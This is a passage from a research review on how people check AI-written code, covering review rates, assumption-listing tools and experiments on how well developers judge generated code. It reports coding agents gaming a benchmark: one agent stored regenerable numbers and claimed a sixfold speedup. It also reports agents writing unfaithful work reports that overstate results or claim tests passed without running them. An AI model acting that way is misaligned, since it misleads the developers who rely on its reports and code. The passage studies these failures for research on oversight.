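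These habits would work fairly well for the experienced developer checking the login program, because a quick look could reveal that it uses MD5. But a reviewer who doesn't already know a requirement wouldn't learn it from any of them. The respondents were people who followed AI programming tools on GitHub, only about 4% of those invited replied, and they described their habits from memory. They were also checking suggestions they had just requested, often only a few lines long. The survey is therefore useful mainly as a record of how developers checked AI-generated code before coding agents.

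In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests and reviews only from AI agents for another 22.7%. The remaining 15.9% had some visible human participation.

In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that people ignore the agents' pull requests because an AI wrote them. Duma and colleagues had no way to detect when a maintainer read a change carefully and approved it without commenting, but their count of human participation includes remarks as brief as "thanks".

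How people participated did differ. In the same projects, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix an error or run a test, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A person giving such an instruction may have read the code closely, or may only have seen that a check failed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

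Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes in review were large:

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
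| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. People seem to have taken some care when they did review AI-written pull requests. After adjusting for size, these pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other work by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision.

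Reading every changed line would be difficult. *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, a practitioner's blog post, cites code review research to suggest a maximum of about 400 lines an hour, beyond which reviewers find few defects. In He and colleagues' data, the average developer's changes rose from about 5,200 lines a month to about 12,500. At 400 lines an hour, one developer's monthly output would have needed roughly 13 hours of review before the mandate and 31 hours afterwards. Some of those lines presumably needed only a glance, but most reviewers could not absorb the increase by reading a little faster.

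It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Within a week of an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixing errors. He et al. call this result only suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix involved the same files as the earlier pull request. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

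These measures are particularly weak for unstated requirements, because people can only fix problems they discover. If the company had merged the login program, the lost sessions might well have led to a fix within a week, but the missing token expiry could have remained for years without affecting any of the figures.

Reviewers say they want more than passing tests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners with code review experience how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For a refactor, which reorganises code but should leave its behaviour the same, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and 19.7% an AI-written one. For routine cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. For login and other security code, they were 8.4% and 5.4%.

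The questions about AI-written code always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. The respondents' comments explain some of their caution. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication changes, 60% mentioned asking for tests or other evidence, and 38% mentioned having to reconstruct missing intent or context. The developer in the table lacks this intent and context when judging the sessions and the linear search. Some respondents also asked for threat models, which describe how an attacker might misuse a system. A threat model for the login program would probably have covered stolen tokens.

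The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest that reviewers under pressure may not act in line with what they want, although the two studies concern different people. A study by Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) may give more direct evidence of how professionals reason about these decisions. They have collected 163 survey responses in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, but their paper, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, describes the study plan and reports no results.

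### Approving code without understanding it

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI has removed a safeguard that programmers took for granted. Developers used to have to understand unfamiliar code before making a significant change to it, because otherwise the change would probably fail. Spinellis calls this a control gate. Now an AI tool can produce a change that passes every automated check, and the developer has no objective sign of whether they understand it.

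On this view, reviewers have to assess their own understanding as well as the code, and Spinellis thinks people are bad at judging how well they understand something. He cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which students believed they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He also argues that AI-generated code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that automation bias makes people more likely to miss problems the automation did not address, such as a missing test.

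The condition of interpretation is harder to meet when reviewers wrongly feel sure they understand the code, because they have no reason to slow down or ask for help. In Liang and colleagues' survey, only 5.6% of respondents said they often had trouble understanding generated code. That may mean the code was easy to understand, but people who overestimated their understanding would have given the same answer.

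Spinellis's argument relies mostly on psychological research about other tasks, and he reports no experiment on code review. Balepur and colleagues' experiment provides some direct support, since students who used an agent finished their game more accurately but understood less of its code. However, the old safeguard never offered much protection against missing requirements, since developers who write every line by hand can forget token expiry too. It tested whether developers understood the code well enough to change it, not whether the code met the user's needs.

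A reasonable reply to Spinellis is that developers have never read everything. They rely on tests to catch errors and on conventions to make code predictable, so they can save their attention for what is unusual. One participant in Khojah and colleagues' study would only glance at labelled code for something "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the tests. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to make a similar distinction, since most would accept cleanup without an explanation but very few would accept security code without one.

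*Software 2.0* takes this reply much further. In it, a developer describes using a security-critical program in production for months while rarely reviewing its AI-written code. The program analyses the structure of bash and PowerShell commands. This is a favourable case because both languages already have rules, so a developer can check the program's output against them without knowing what any particular customer wants. He emphasises narrow, detailed tasks, thorough verification and quick feedback, and accepts that most projects lack the properties that would let developers stop reviewing code.

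Tests can enforce some unstated requirements too, since a good existing test suite checks that a new feature doesn't break anything else. They are much less useful for a need that nobody has thought of. One developer in Khojah and colleagues' study worried that AI-generated code might pass the tests and still be logically wrong, and the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong programs after writing their own tests.

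Conventions may help more with the login program. Suppose the shop's developers require every login system to use one approved library, which hashes passwords securely, stores sessions in a database and makes tokens expire. A reviewer then only has to check that the code uses the library properly, and can spot code that doesn't, even if they would have overlooked a missing expiry check. Someone with the necessary knowledge has already made these decisions, so later reviewers don't need to remember them all.

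This answers Spinellis well where such conventions exist and people keep them up to date, but less well for a shop owner working alone with an agent, who may not know that a suitable library exists. A general convention also cannot include facts that only the owner knows. If the approved library ended every session after fifteen minutes, the login program could follow the convention and the cafés would still lose their orders.

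## Whether a list of assumptions is complete and true to the code

A shop owner working alone with an agent could ask it to state its assumptions along with the code. For such a list to be enough to judge the code by, three premises have to hold:

1. The list names every implicit assumption that matters.
2. Each entry describes the code truly.
3. The reviewer judges each entry correctly.

A reviewer will find every choice in the code that conflicts with an unstated requirement if the list of assumptions is complete, the list is true to the code, and the reviewer can recognize a conflict when reading it. If any of these conditions fails, the reviewer may miss a conflict. A list for the login program could leave out password hashing, say that the program uses bcrypt when it uses MD5, or describe MD5 accurately to an owner who has never heard of it. The third failure depends on the reviewer,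 but researchers can test whether a list is complete and true without one.

There is no clear limit to the implicit assumptions in even a tiny program, so a complete list can only mean one that includes every assumption the user would want to know about. Whoever writes the list has to judge which ones those are, even though the request leaves out many of the user's needs.

### How AssumptionMiner works

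Wu's AssumptionMiner lists the assumptions in generated code. In its detailed procedure, a language model receives the original request and the finished code, then looks for decisions in the code, although the tool's general description presents the code and the list as products of a single step. The list is therefore an interpretation of the code, not a record of how the model came to write it, so a model other than the one that wrote the code can produce the list.

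Following the prompt, the model first works through every design decision that the request did not require and names a realistic alternative to each. It then converts the results into fixed-format records that other software can use. Each record has a category, a description of the assumption, a rationale, at least one alternative, a severity rating and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the record for the login program's passwords, the assumption is that the program hashes them with MD5, a broken algorithm, and the first alternative is bcrypt. The rationale should explain the reason for the choice, but a model that sees only the request and the code has to guess.

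AssumptionMiner then links each record to lines of code. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for a piece of the program, such as a function call or an assignment. The tool takes keywords from the record and searches for them in the kinds of node that suit the record's category. For an assumption about errors, for example, it searches the blocks that handle exceptions. It then narrows each match to a small region.

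The records appear beside the code as cards coloured by severity, and the developer can confirm an assumption, rewrite it or choose one of the alternatives. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a model receives the affected region, the revised assumption and up to five lines of code on either side, then rewrites only that region.

This keeps revisions small, which leaves less code to review again. Wu measured them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version. The average was 0.244, compared with 0.306 when a model edited the whole program and 0.549 when it rewrote the program from scratch. But only 83.3% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Most failed because a change to one assumption broke code that depended on another. For instance, switching to bcrypt could break the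 code that handles a wrong password. Wu did not test whether the programs that compiled implemented the revised assumption.

### How much the lists leave out

Wu scored the tool's lists against reference lists for the benchmark's 180 tasks. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, using the same prompt as the tool. Two developers, one of them Wu, then checked the assumptions for the 30 specially written tasks and kept 109 of 111. Nobody checked the other 567 of the benchmark's 676 assumptions.

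The developers judged whether each assumption GPT-4o listed was valid, but they did not check whether it had missed any. The scores measure how well a model reproduces GPT-4o's lists, so a list could match perfectly and still leave out an important assumption that GPT-4o overlooked.

Precision is the share of the tool's entries that match a reference entry, and recall is the share of reference entries that the tool finds. If P is precision and R is recall, the two combine into a single score:

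F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Wu used two rules to decide whether two entries match. The lenient rule requires only that both entries concern the same task and fall into the same category. An entry about limiting failed logins could match one about how the program reports a wrong password, because both concern error policy. The strict rule also requires the descriptions to be similar enough that they probably refer to the same decision.

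| Method | F1, lenient | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Best combination of open models | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Reading the code's comments, without a model | 0.225 | 0.079 |

The open models, which anyone can download and run, are the fairer test because they did not generate the reference lists. The best combination merges the lists from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. All the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

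GPT-4o did not fully reproduce even its own lists when given the same prompt again; its strict recall was 0.825. Some of the apparent misses may be matching errors, since the strict rule agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 trial pairs.

Recall of 0.825 sounds high, but a list is complete only if it misses nothing. Suppose a function has four assumptions, about the average in this benchmark, and the tool finds each one independently with probability 0.825. The chance that it finds all four is

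0.825⁴ ≈ 0.46

so fewer than half of the lists would be complete. For a larger program with 20 assumptions, the chance falls to about 2%. Misses may not be independent, however. If they cluster in a few difficult functions, up to 82.5% of the four-assumption lists could be complete. If they are spread as evenly as possible, it could be as few as 30%.

The best combination of open models did worse. It produced 689 entries against 676 in the reference lists, so its strict F1 of 0.662 implies about 452 matches and a recall of 0.67. By the same estimate, it would produce a complete list for a function with four assumptions only about 20% of the time. This is partly because the combination keeps only one entry per category. For example, the function that finds two numbers adding up to a target makes two choices about error policy, so the combined list must omit one.

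The models performed worst on security and persistence, the categories that matter most for the login program. Even under the lenient rule, GPT-4o and the two larger open models had F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.53 on security and between 0.59 and 0.67 on persistence. GPT-4o found three of the benchmark's five security assumptions and four of its eight persistence assumptions. With so few assumptions in each category, one more success would change these scores noticeably.

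Wu's examples include both kinds of error that would worry the shop owner. In one, the code kept its data in an in-memory dictionary, and the tool did not mention that the data would be lost when the program stopped. In the other, the code returned a token, and the tool reported that tokens expire after an hour, although nothing in the code set an expiry. Wu suggests requiring the tool to point to evidence in the code before it lists a security assumption. That would probably prevent the invented expiry, but it might also suppress the true and more useful entry that tokens never expire, because no line of code shows this.

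More reliable links to code would help a reviewer check the entries. Wu counted a link as correct if the lines it shared with the reference region made up at least half of the lines covered by the two together. On the 109 checked assumptions, 56.9% of the tool's links were correct. Using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the lines raised this to 64.2%, while with GPT-4o it was 56.0%. A reviewer who follows a link will therefore often land on the wrong lines, or on a region much larger than the relevant one.

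No developers used AssumptionMiner in the study. The two who checked the benchmark judged reference entries, and Wu leaves for future work the question of whether the tool improves developers' decisions.

### Starting from the request

HiddenLens, the tool by Singh and colleagues, looks for hidden assumptions in a written requirement before any code exists. It has six layers:

1. BERT, a small and fairly old language model, scores each word by how widely the model spreads its attention when processing it. Singh and colleagues take a wide spread as a sign that the word's meaning is unsettled, and they select words that score above 60% of the highest score in the sentence.
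2. A larger language model reasons step by step about what each selected word takes for granted. It states the assumption, the risk if the assumption is wrong and a question that would settle it.
3. A classifier assigns the assumption to one of six categories, such as security or usability.
4. A language model suggests three to five possible answers to the question.
5. An analyst chooses an answer, writes another or asks for the question in plain English.
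6. The software replaces the original word with the answer.

The tool should leave clear sentences unchanged, but its cut-off depends on the highest score in each sentence, so the highest-scoring word will always pass. The tool will therefore ask about almost any sentence, however clear. This may help find missing requirements, because a clear word such as "token" could prompt a question about expiry. But every assumption has to start from a word in the request, so a request for a login system that doesn't mention passwords might never lead to a question about resetting them.

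Singh and colleagues tested the tool on a collection of 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions. Its precision was 0.81, its recall 0.78 and its F1 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a language model with simple instructions and 0.46 for a list of vague keywords. A language model annotated the collection, and the annotation software skipped any requirement in which that model found no assumptions. As with AssumptionMiner, these scores cannot show what the annotating model missed.

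The matching rule is also weak. An assumption counted as correct if it scored at least 0.4 against a reference assumption on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For example, "session tokens expire after one hour" and "session tokens never expire" contradict each other but would match with a score of 0.6. They share the sequence "session tokens expire", which is three of the six words in the first and three of the four in the second.

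The last layer can also damage the requirement. Singh and colleagues present tidy rewritten requirements in their main example, a hospital system, but a sample of the software's output includes a garbled sentence with the words "staff schedules staff schedules". An analyst would notice this, but a fluent substitution that changed the meaning would be harder to catch.

### Which method can reveal an omission

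Wu's own list includes the fact that the login program's tokens never expire. A tool that starts from the code can report this only if it already has the information that login systems usually include expiry logic.

A tool that starts from the request is better able to raise the question of how long a session should last, because it looks for the assumptions a competent architect would need to make. It could ask before anyone writes code. But it cannot check whether the finished program does what the answer requires. An agent may explain a requirement correctly and then fail to implement it.

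The two methods could work together. One model would list what the request seems to need, and another would look for each item in the code. Any item it didn't find would be a possible omission. Neither study tested this, and it would still depend on how well the first model guessed the user's needs.

Starting from the code can expose choices so strange that nobody would think to rule them out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so it saved only the number needed to generate them again and reported about six times the original speed. Nobody had thought to write a requirement that the store keep the values its users supply. An accurate list of the code's assumptions would have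 included that every value can be regenerated, and any reader who knew what the store was for would have objected.

### Why nobody can certify that a list is complete

Krentsel and colleagues use this case in a more general argument. They distinguish the stakeholders' intent, I, from the written requirements, R, and call the difference the requirement gap. To certify that the gap has closed, someone would have to show that, in every relevant situation, R permits exactly the behaviour that the stakeholders would accept. One way would be to record the stakeholders' judgement of every possible behaviour, but they give three reasons why this is generally impossible:

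- People often know what they want without being able to state it. They can judge a particular result more easily than they can give the general rule behind their judgement.
- People discover some of their requirements only by using the system. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued the first one.
- The relevant situations are too many and too varied to list, and they change over time.

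The alternative is to replace the stakeholders with something that predicts their judgements. A model trained on their past judgements could match every one of those judgements and still be wrong about a new case. Formal rules would have to capture how people apply unspoken knowledge and change their minds, and nobody knows how to write such rules.

The argument has exceptions. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, that requirement covers the whole intent, and there are only 65,536 pairs to consider. But if someone also cares how much power the adder uses, the certificate no longer covers everything they want.

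This argument seems right, but it shows only that the shop owner can never infer from a list that nothing is missing. A list can still be complete, even if no one can prove it. The argument also does not show that most lists are seriously incomplete, and a list that names three assumptions out of four may still be well worth reading.

Asking more models to review the list helps only to a limited extent. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who rely on the same requirements and context may all overlook the same omission. A second model can still help find assumptions that are visible in the code. On Wu's benchmark, keeping every entry listed by either of two open models raised lenient recall from 75.3%, for the better model alone, to 85.7%, although precision fell. But a second model would not have helped with how long the cafés take to order, because that could not have been inferred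 from the code.

### When descriptions do not match the code

A false entry can do more harm than a missing one. An engineer who reads that tokens expire after an hour has a reason not to check, but might have checked if the list hadn't mentioned expiry. Truth is easier to test than completeness, because a reviewer can compare each entry with the code. Wu's precision scores don't directly measure whether entries are true, since an entry can be true but absent from GPT-4o's list. The closest evidence comes from pull requests and other reports in which agents describe their own work.

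Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a score based on three parts:

s = 0.3·s_scope + 0.4·s_files + 0.3·s_task

The first part of the score is higher when the description's length suits the size of the change. The second depends on whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, and the third on whether the wording suits the type of task. Scores below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell into this group. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

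They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the extent of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. The rest fell into five smaller categories.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a high mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests with a high mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted ones. Gong and colleagues found that both differences remained after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they do not claim that the descriptions caused the differences.

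Much of the difference in acceptance comes from Copilot. It submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Many seem to have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for markers of work in progress. Maintainers may have rejected the empty ones because there was nothing to merge. For the other four agents together, Gong and colleagues' figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for pull requests with a high mismatch and 82% for those without. The difference in merge time was statistically significant only for OpenAI Codex.

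The 1.7% probably underestimates even the mismatches the score was designed to find. Two of the researchers judged 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and that 74.2% of the mismatches it flagged were real. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true figure would be about 2.4%.

More importantly for assumption lists, the score can't detect most false statements about behaviour. Suppose a pull request adds the login program and some tests, and its description falsely states that tokens expire after an hour. The score could still be close to 1, because the description's length is reasonable, the right kinds of file have changed, and the wording suits a new feature.

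### Why similar text can contain a false claim

Two studies found that agents' descriptions mostly resemble their changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It used CodeBERT, a model that converts text and code into vectors (lists of numbers) meant to represent meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between each description's vector and its diff's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

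Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 647 pull requests by agents with 571 by people. Agents scored higher on commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved change, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68 for people. They scored slightly lower on descriptions of the whole pull request, at 0.86 against 0.88.

The descriptions could contain many false claims and still produce these results. A description and a diff have similar vectors when they are about the same things, even if what the description says about them is false. Adding "not" to one sentence in a long description reverses that sentence's meaning but barely changes the description's wording. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, half of the agents' pull requests scored between 0.91 and 0.96, which leaves little room to distinguish a sound description from one with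 a single serious error. They also did not report what an unrelated description and diff would score, so 0.94 is hard to interpret.

Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests and so left out rejected ones, where mismatches may be more common. Pham and Ghaleb compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, not with the code, so similarity goes up if an agent makes the same false claim in both places. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

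Gong and colleagues tested whether this kind of similarity could detect mismatches. A method based on text vectors flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in their hand-checked sample were correct. Its F1 was 0.150, compared with 0.630 for their own score.

### Checking claims one at a time

Researchers find far more errors when they check each claim separately. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports in which agents described their work to developers. They compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the record of the agent's actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

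This is consistent with the 1.7% for pull requests, because one error is enough to count a report as affected, whereas Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that, as a whole, fitted the change badly. "Unfaithful" also covers claims that went beyond the evidence, some of which may have been true. The reports came from developers who had agreed to share their sessions on public projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

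Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Many of these overstatements accompanied real changes and passing tests. In one case, an agent had to keep sessions from a project's main branch out of a list offered to users. It added a filter, its tests passed, and it reported that the program removed those sessions. But in one situation, an earlier line ended the search before the program had collected the information the filter needed, so the filter did nothing. An assumption list could easily contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who looked up the entry would find a filter in the code that seemed to confirm it.

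Entries in an assumption list are often simpler than these claims. "The program hashes passwords with MD5" describes one line of code, and a model is unlikely to get it wrong. A model is more likely to be wrong about what happens under particular conditions, such as after a restart or an hour later, because that depends on how several parts of the program work together.

The source of the list may also matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues also used. On average, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions, which is unsurprising because a typical session had 59 actions, many of them not worth reporting. More relevantly, reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. An agent that planned to make tokens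 expire and then dropped the idea might still report that they expire.

Part of this finding follows from how the study measured it. The study reduced the plan, the actions and the report to sequences of broad types of step, such as reading or writing a file. It then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the plan and subtracted how much appeared in the actions. The result can be above zero only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the actions. The drift may still be real, but the correlation probably exaggerates it. A list drawn from the finished code, as in AssumptionMiner, would avoid the risk of drift either way.

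It is unclear whether the problem is improving. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, found that misalignment between developers and agents became less frequent per user turn between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. The number of inaccurate reports could therefore have risen or fallen. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checked 14 combinations of model and software for serious reporting failures, such as claiming that tests had passed without running any. Gemini CLI had such a failure in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations had none. The tasks were short and the failures were obvious, unlike the filter that silently did nothing.

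Another model can catch many false claims if it has the right instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the work. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct.

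A model can be too lenient when judging claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, to decide whether the record supported each claim in the reports. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person reading the same records accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Running the program can be a more convincing check on a claim about its behaviour than another model's opinion. An agent that lists a one-hour token expiry could include a test that logs in, moves the program's clock forward two hours and tries the token again. If the token still works, the entry is false, and the shop owner can see this without reading any code.

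## Whether reviewers judge stated assumptions correctly

A shop owner who receives a complete and true list of assumptions still has to decide which of them are acceptable. If some entries might be false, the owner has to notice those too. A reader can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. For example, a model might write any of these entries about the login program, which keeps its sessions in memory and hashes passwords with MD5:

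| Entry | True of the code? | Acceptable to the owner? | What happens if the owner believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The program allows three wrong passwords" | Yes | Yes | The owner rightly accepts it |
| "Customers must log in again after a server restart" | Yes | No | The owner rightly objects |
| "Customers stay logged in after a server restart" | No | Yes | The owner accepts a program that doesn't do this |
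| "The program stores passwords as plain text" | No | No | The owner objects to a fault the program doesn't have |

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people judge lists of stated assumptions, but two studies of related tasks gave results that seem to conflict. In one, programmers judged code much better after answering questions about particular inputs and outputs. In the other, programmers missed about half of the incorrect general statements about what a function returns.

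### Choosing between concrete results

TiCoder is a research tool that asks users about specific cases before showing them any code. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) and tried it with simulated users. The user describes a function, and a language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then shows the user one test and asks whether the output is what they want.

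It chooses the test that best divides the candidates. Let G⁺ be the candidates that pass a test t and G⁻ those that fail it. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, define it, the test's score is

s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

A test scores 1 if it splits the candidates evenly, so that either answer from the user eliminates half of them, and 0 if all the candidates agree on it.

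Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists, which doesn't specify how to handle repeated elements. If both lists contain 2 twice, the answer could be a set, [2], or a multiset, [2, 2]. Suppose three of five candidates return sets and two keep the repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], all five return [2, 3], so a test with that output scores 0. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], a test with the output [2, 2] scores 2/3, because two candidates pass and three fail.

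The user in Lahiri's example rejects [2, 2], so TiCoder removes the candidates that return it. If the user had accepted it, TiCoder would have removed all the others. The user can also answer that the result is undefined, as with the square root of −4, in which case TiCoder removes nothing. In another version, the user types the correct output instead of accepting or rejecting one. This can remove more candidates, because rejecting [2, 2] would not remove a program that returned an empty list, but typing [2] would.

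TiCoder can bring out a requirement that nobody stated, since the user may not have thought about repeated elements until the question came up. But it does this only where the candidate programs disagree, and Haing and colleagues found that one model's solutions to a problem tend to miss the same requirements. If every candidate login program left out token expiry, a test of expiry would score 0 and TiCoder would give it no priority.

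Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 Python programmers, most of them from academia. Each participant did three short tasks. In each, they had up to 15 minutes to find the correct program among five suggestions or say none was correct, and they could run the code. Four of the suggestions were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. For one task, participants saw all five suggestions at once. For the other two, they first answered questions about two tests, and the tool removed the suggestions that conflicted with their answers.

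| | No questions | Accept or reject an output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the increase to 64% was not. Both versions significantly reduced the reported workload, but the differences in time were not significant.

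Some of the improvement may have come from having fewer suggested programs to examine, since participants who answered the questions correctly had only three or four left. The tests also gave them a starting point for trying the code themselves. The study can't separate these effects from an improvement in judgement.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, however, the tool wrongly proposed that a function for lowercase text should accept "Hello_world", and everyone asked to accept or reject this output rejected it.

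A wrong answer removes every correct program, and the user can then succeed only by concluding that none of the remaining suggestions is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question. When they simulated a user who never makes mistakes, one accept-or-reject question raised the accuracy of GPT-4-32k's top suggestion from 67% to 82% on a collection of short Python problems. They treat this result as an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

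This is a small study from 2024, and newer models may make subtler errors than GPT-3.5 did. There doesn't appear to be a published replication. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) is a plan for a study that builds on TiCoder, and notes that little research has examined the user's role in such methods. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test, which would help show whether TiCoder's way of choosing questions matters or whether any reasonable set of tests would work as well.

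### Judging general statements

An assumption list mostly contains general statements, such as "the function returns each shared element once". A postcondition is a general statement of what must be true of a function's result, in a form that a computer can check. Some researchers have proposed that developers review postconditions instead of code, because postconditions are usually shorter.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can judge stated assumptions reliably. The researchers paired each of 26 short Python functions with one correct and one incorrect postcondition, all written by language models. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right result. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten postconditions. They could see the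 function and its description, and had to assume the function was right.

Most postconditions came with a comment in plain English, which was not always accurate. For a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, the correct postcondition requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of repeats. The comments varied as follows:

| Comment | Relation to the postcondition | In this example |
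|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equivalent | Gives all the conditions |
| Over-specified | Stricter | Adds that each element must occur only once in each input list |
| Under-specified | Less strict | Leaves out that the result has no repeats |
| Incorrect | Stricter in some cases, less strict in others | Requires every shared element, but not sorting or the absence of repeats |
| None | | |

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and it was no higher when they were right. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Accuracy didn't depend measurably on programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing postconditions.

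The most frequently missed error was in a postcondition for the shared-elements function. With *a* and *b* as the input lists, it amounts to:

`result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])`

This postcondition keeps each element of the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. It then sorts the kept elements and requires the result to equal that sorted list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The postcondition keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the result. It drops the 2, which is not in the second list. It therefore requires [1, 1] and rejects the right result.

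The condition about occurring exactly once counts occurrences in the result, where there is only one 1, and not in the first list, so it doesn't prevent repeats as it appears to. The two examples in the function's description don't reveal the error because neither has a repeated element in its first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

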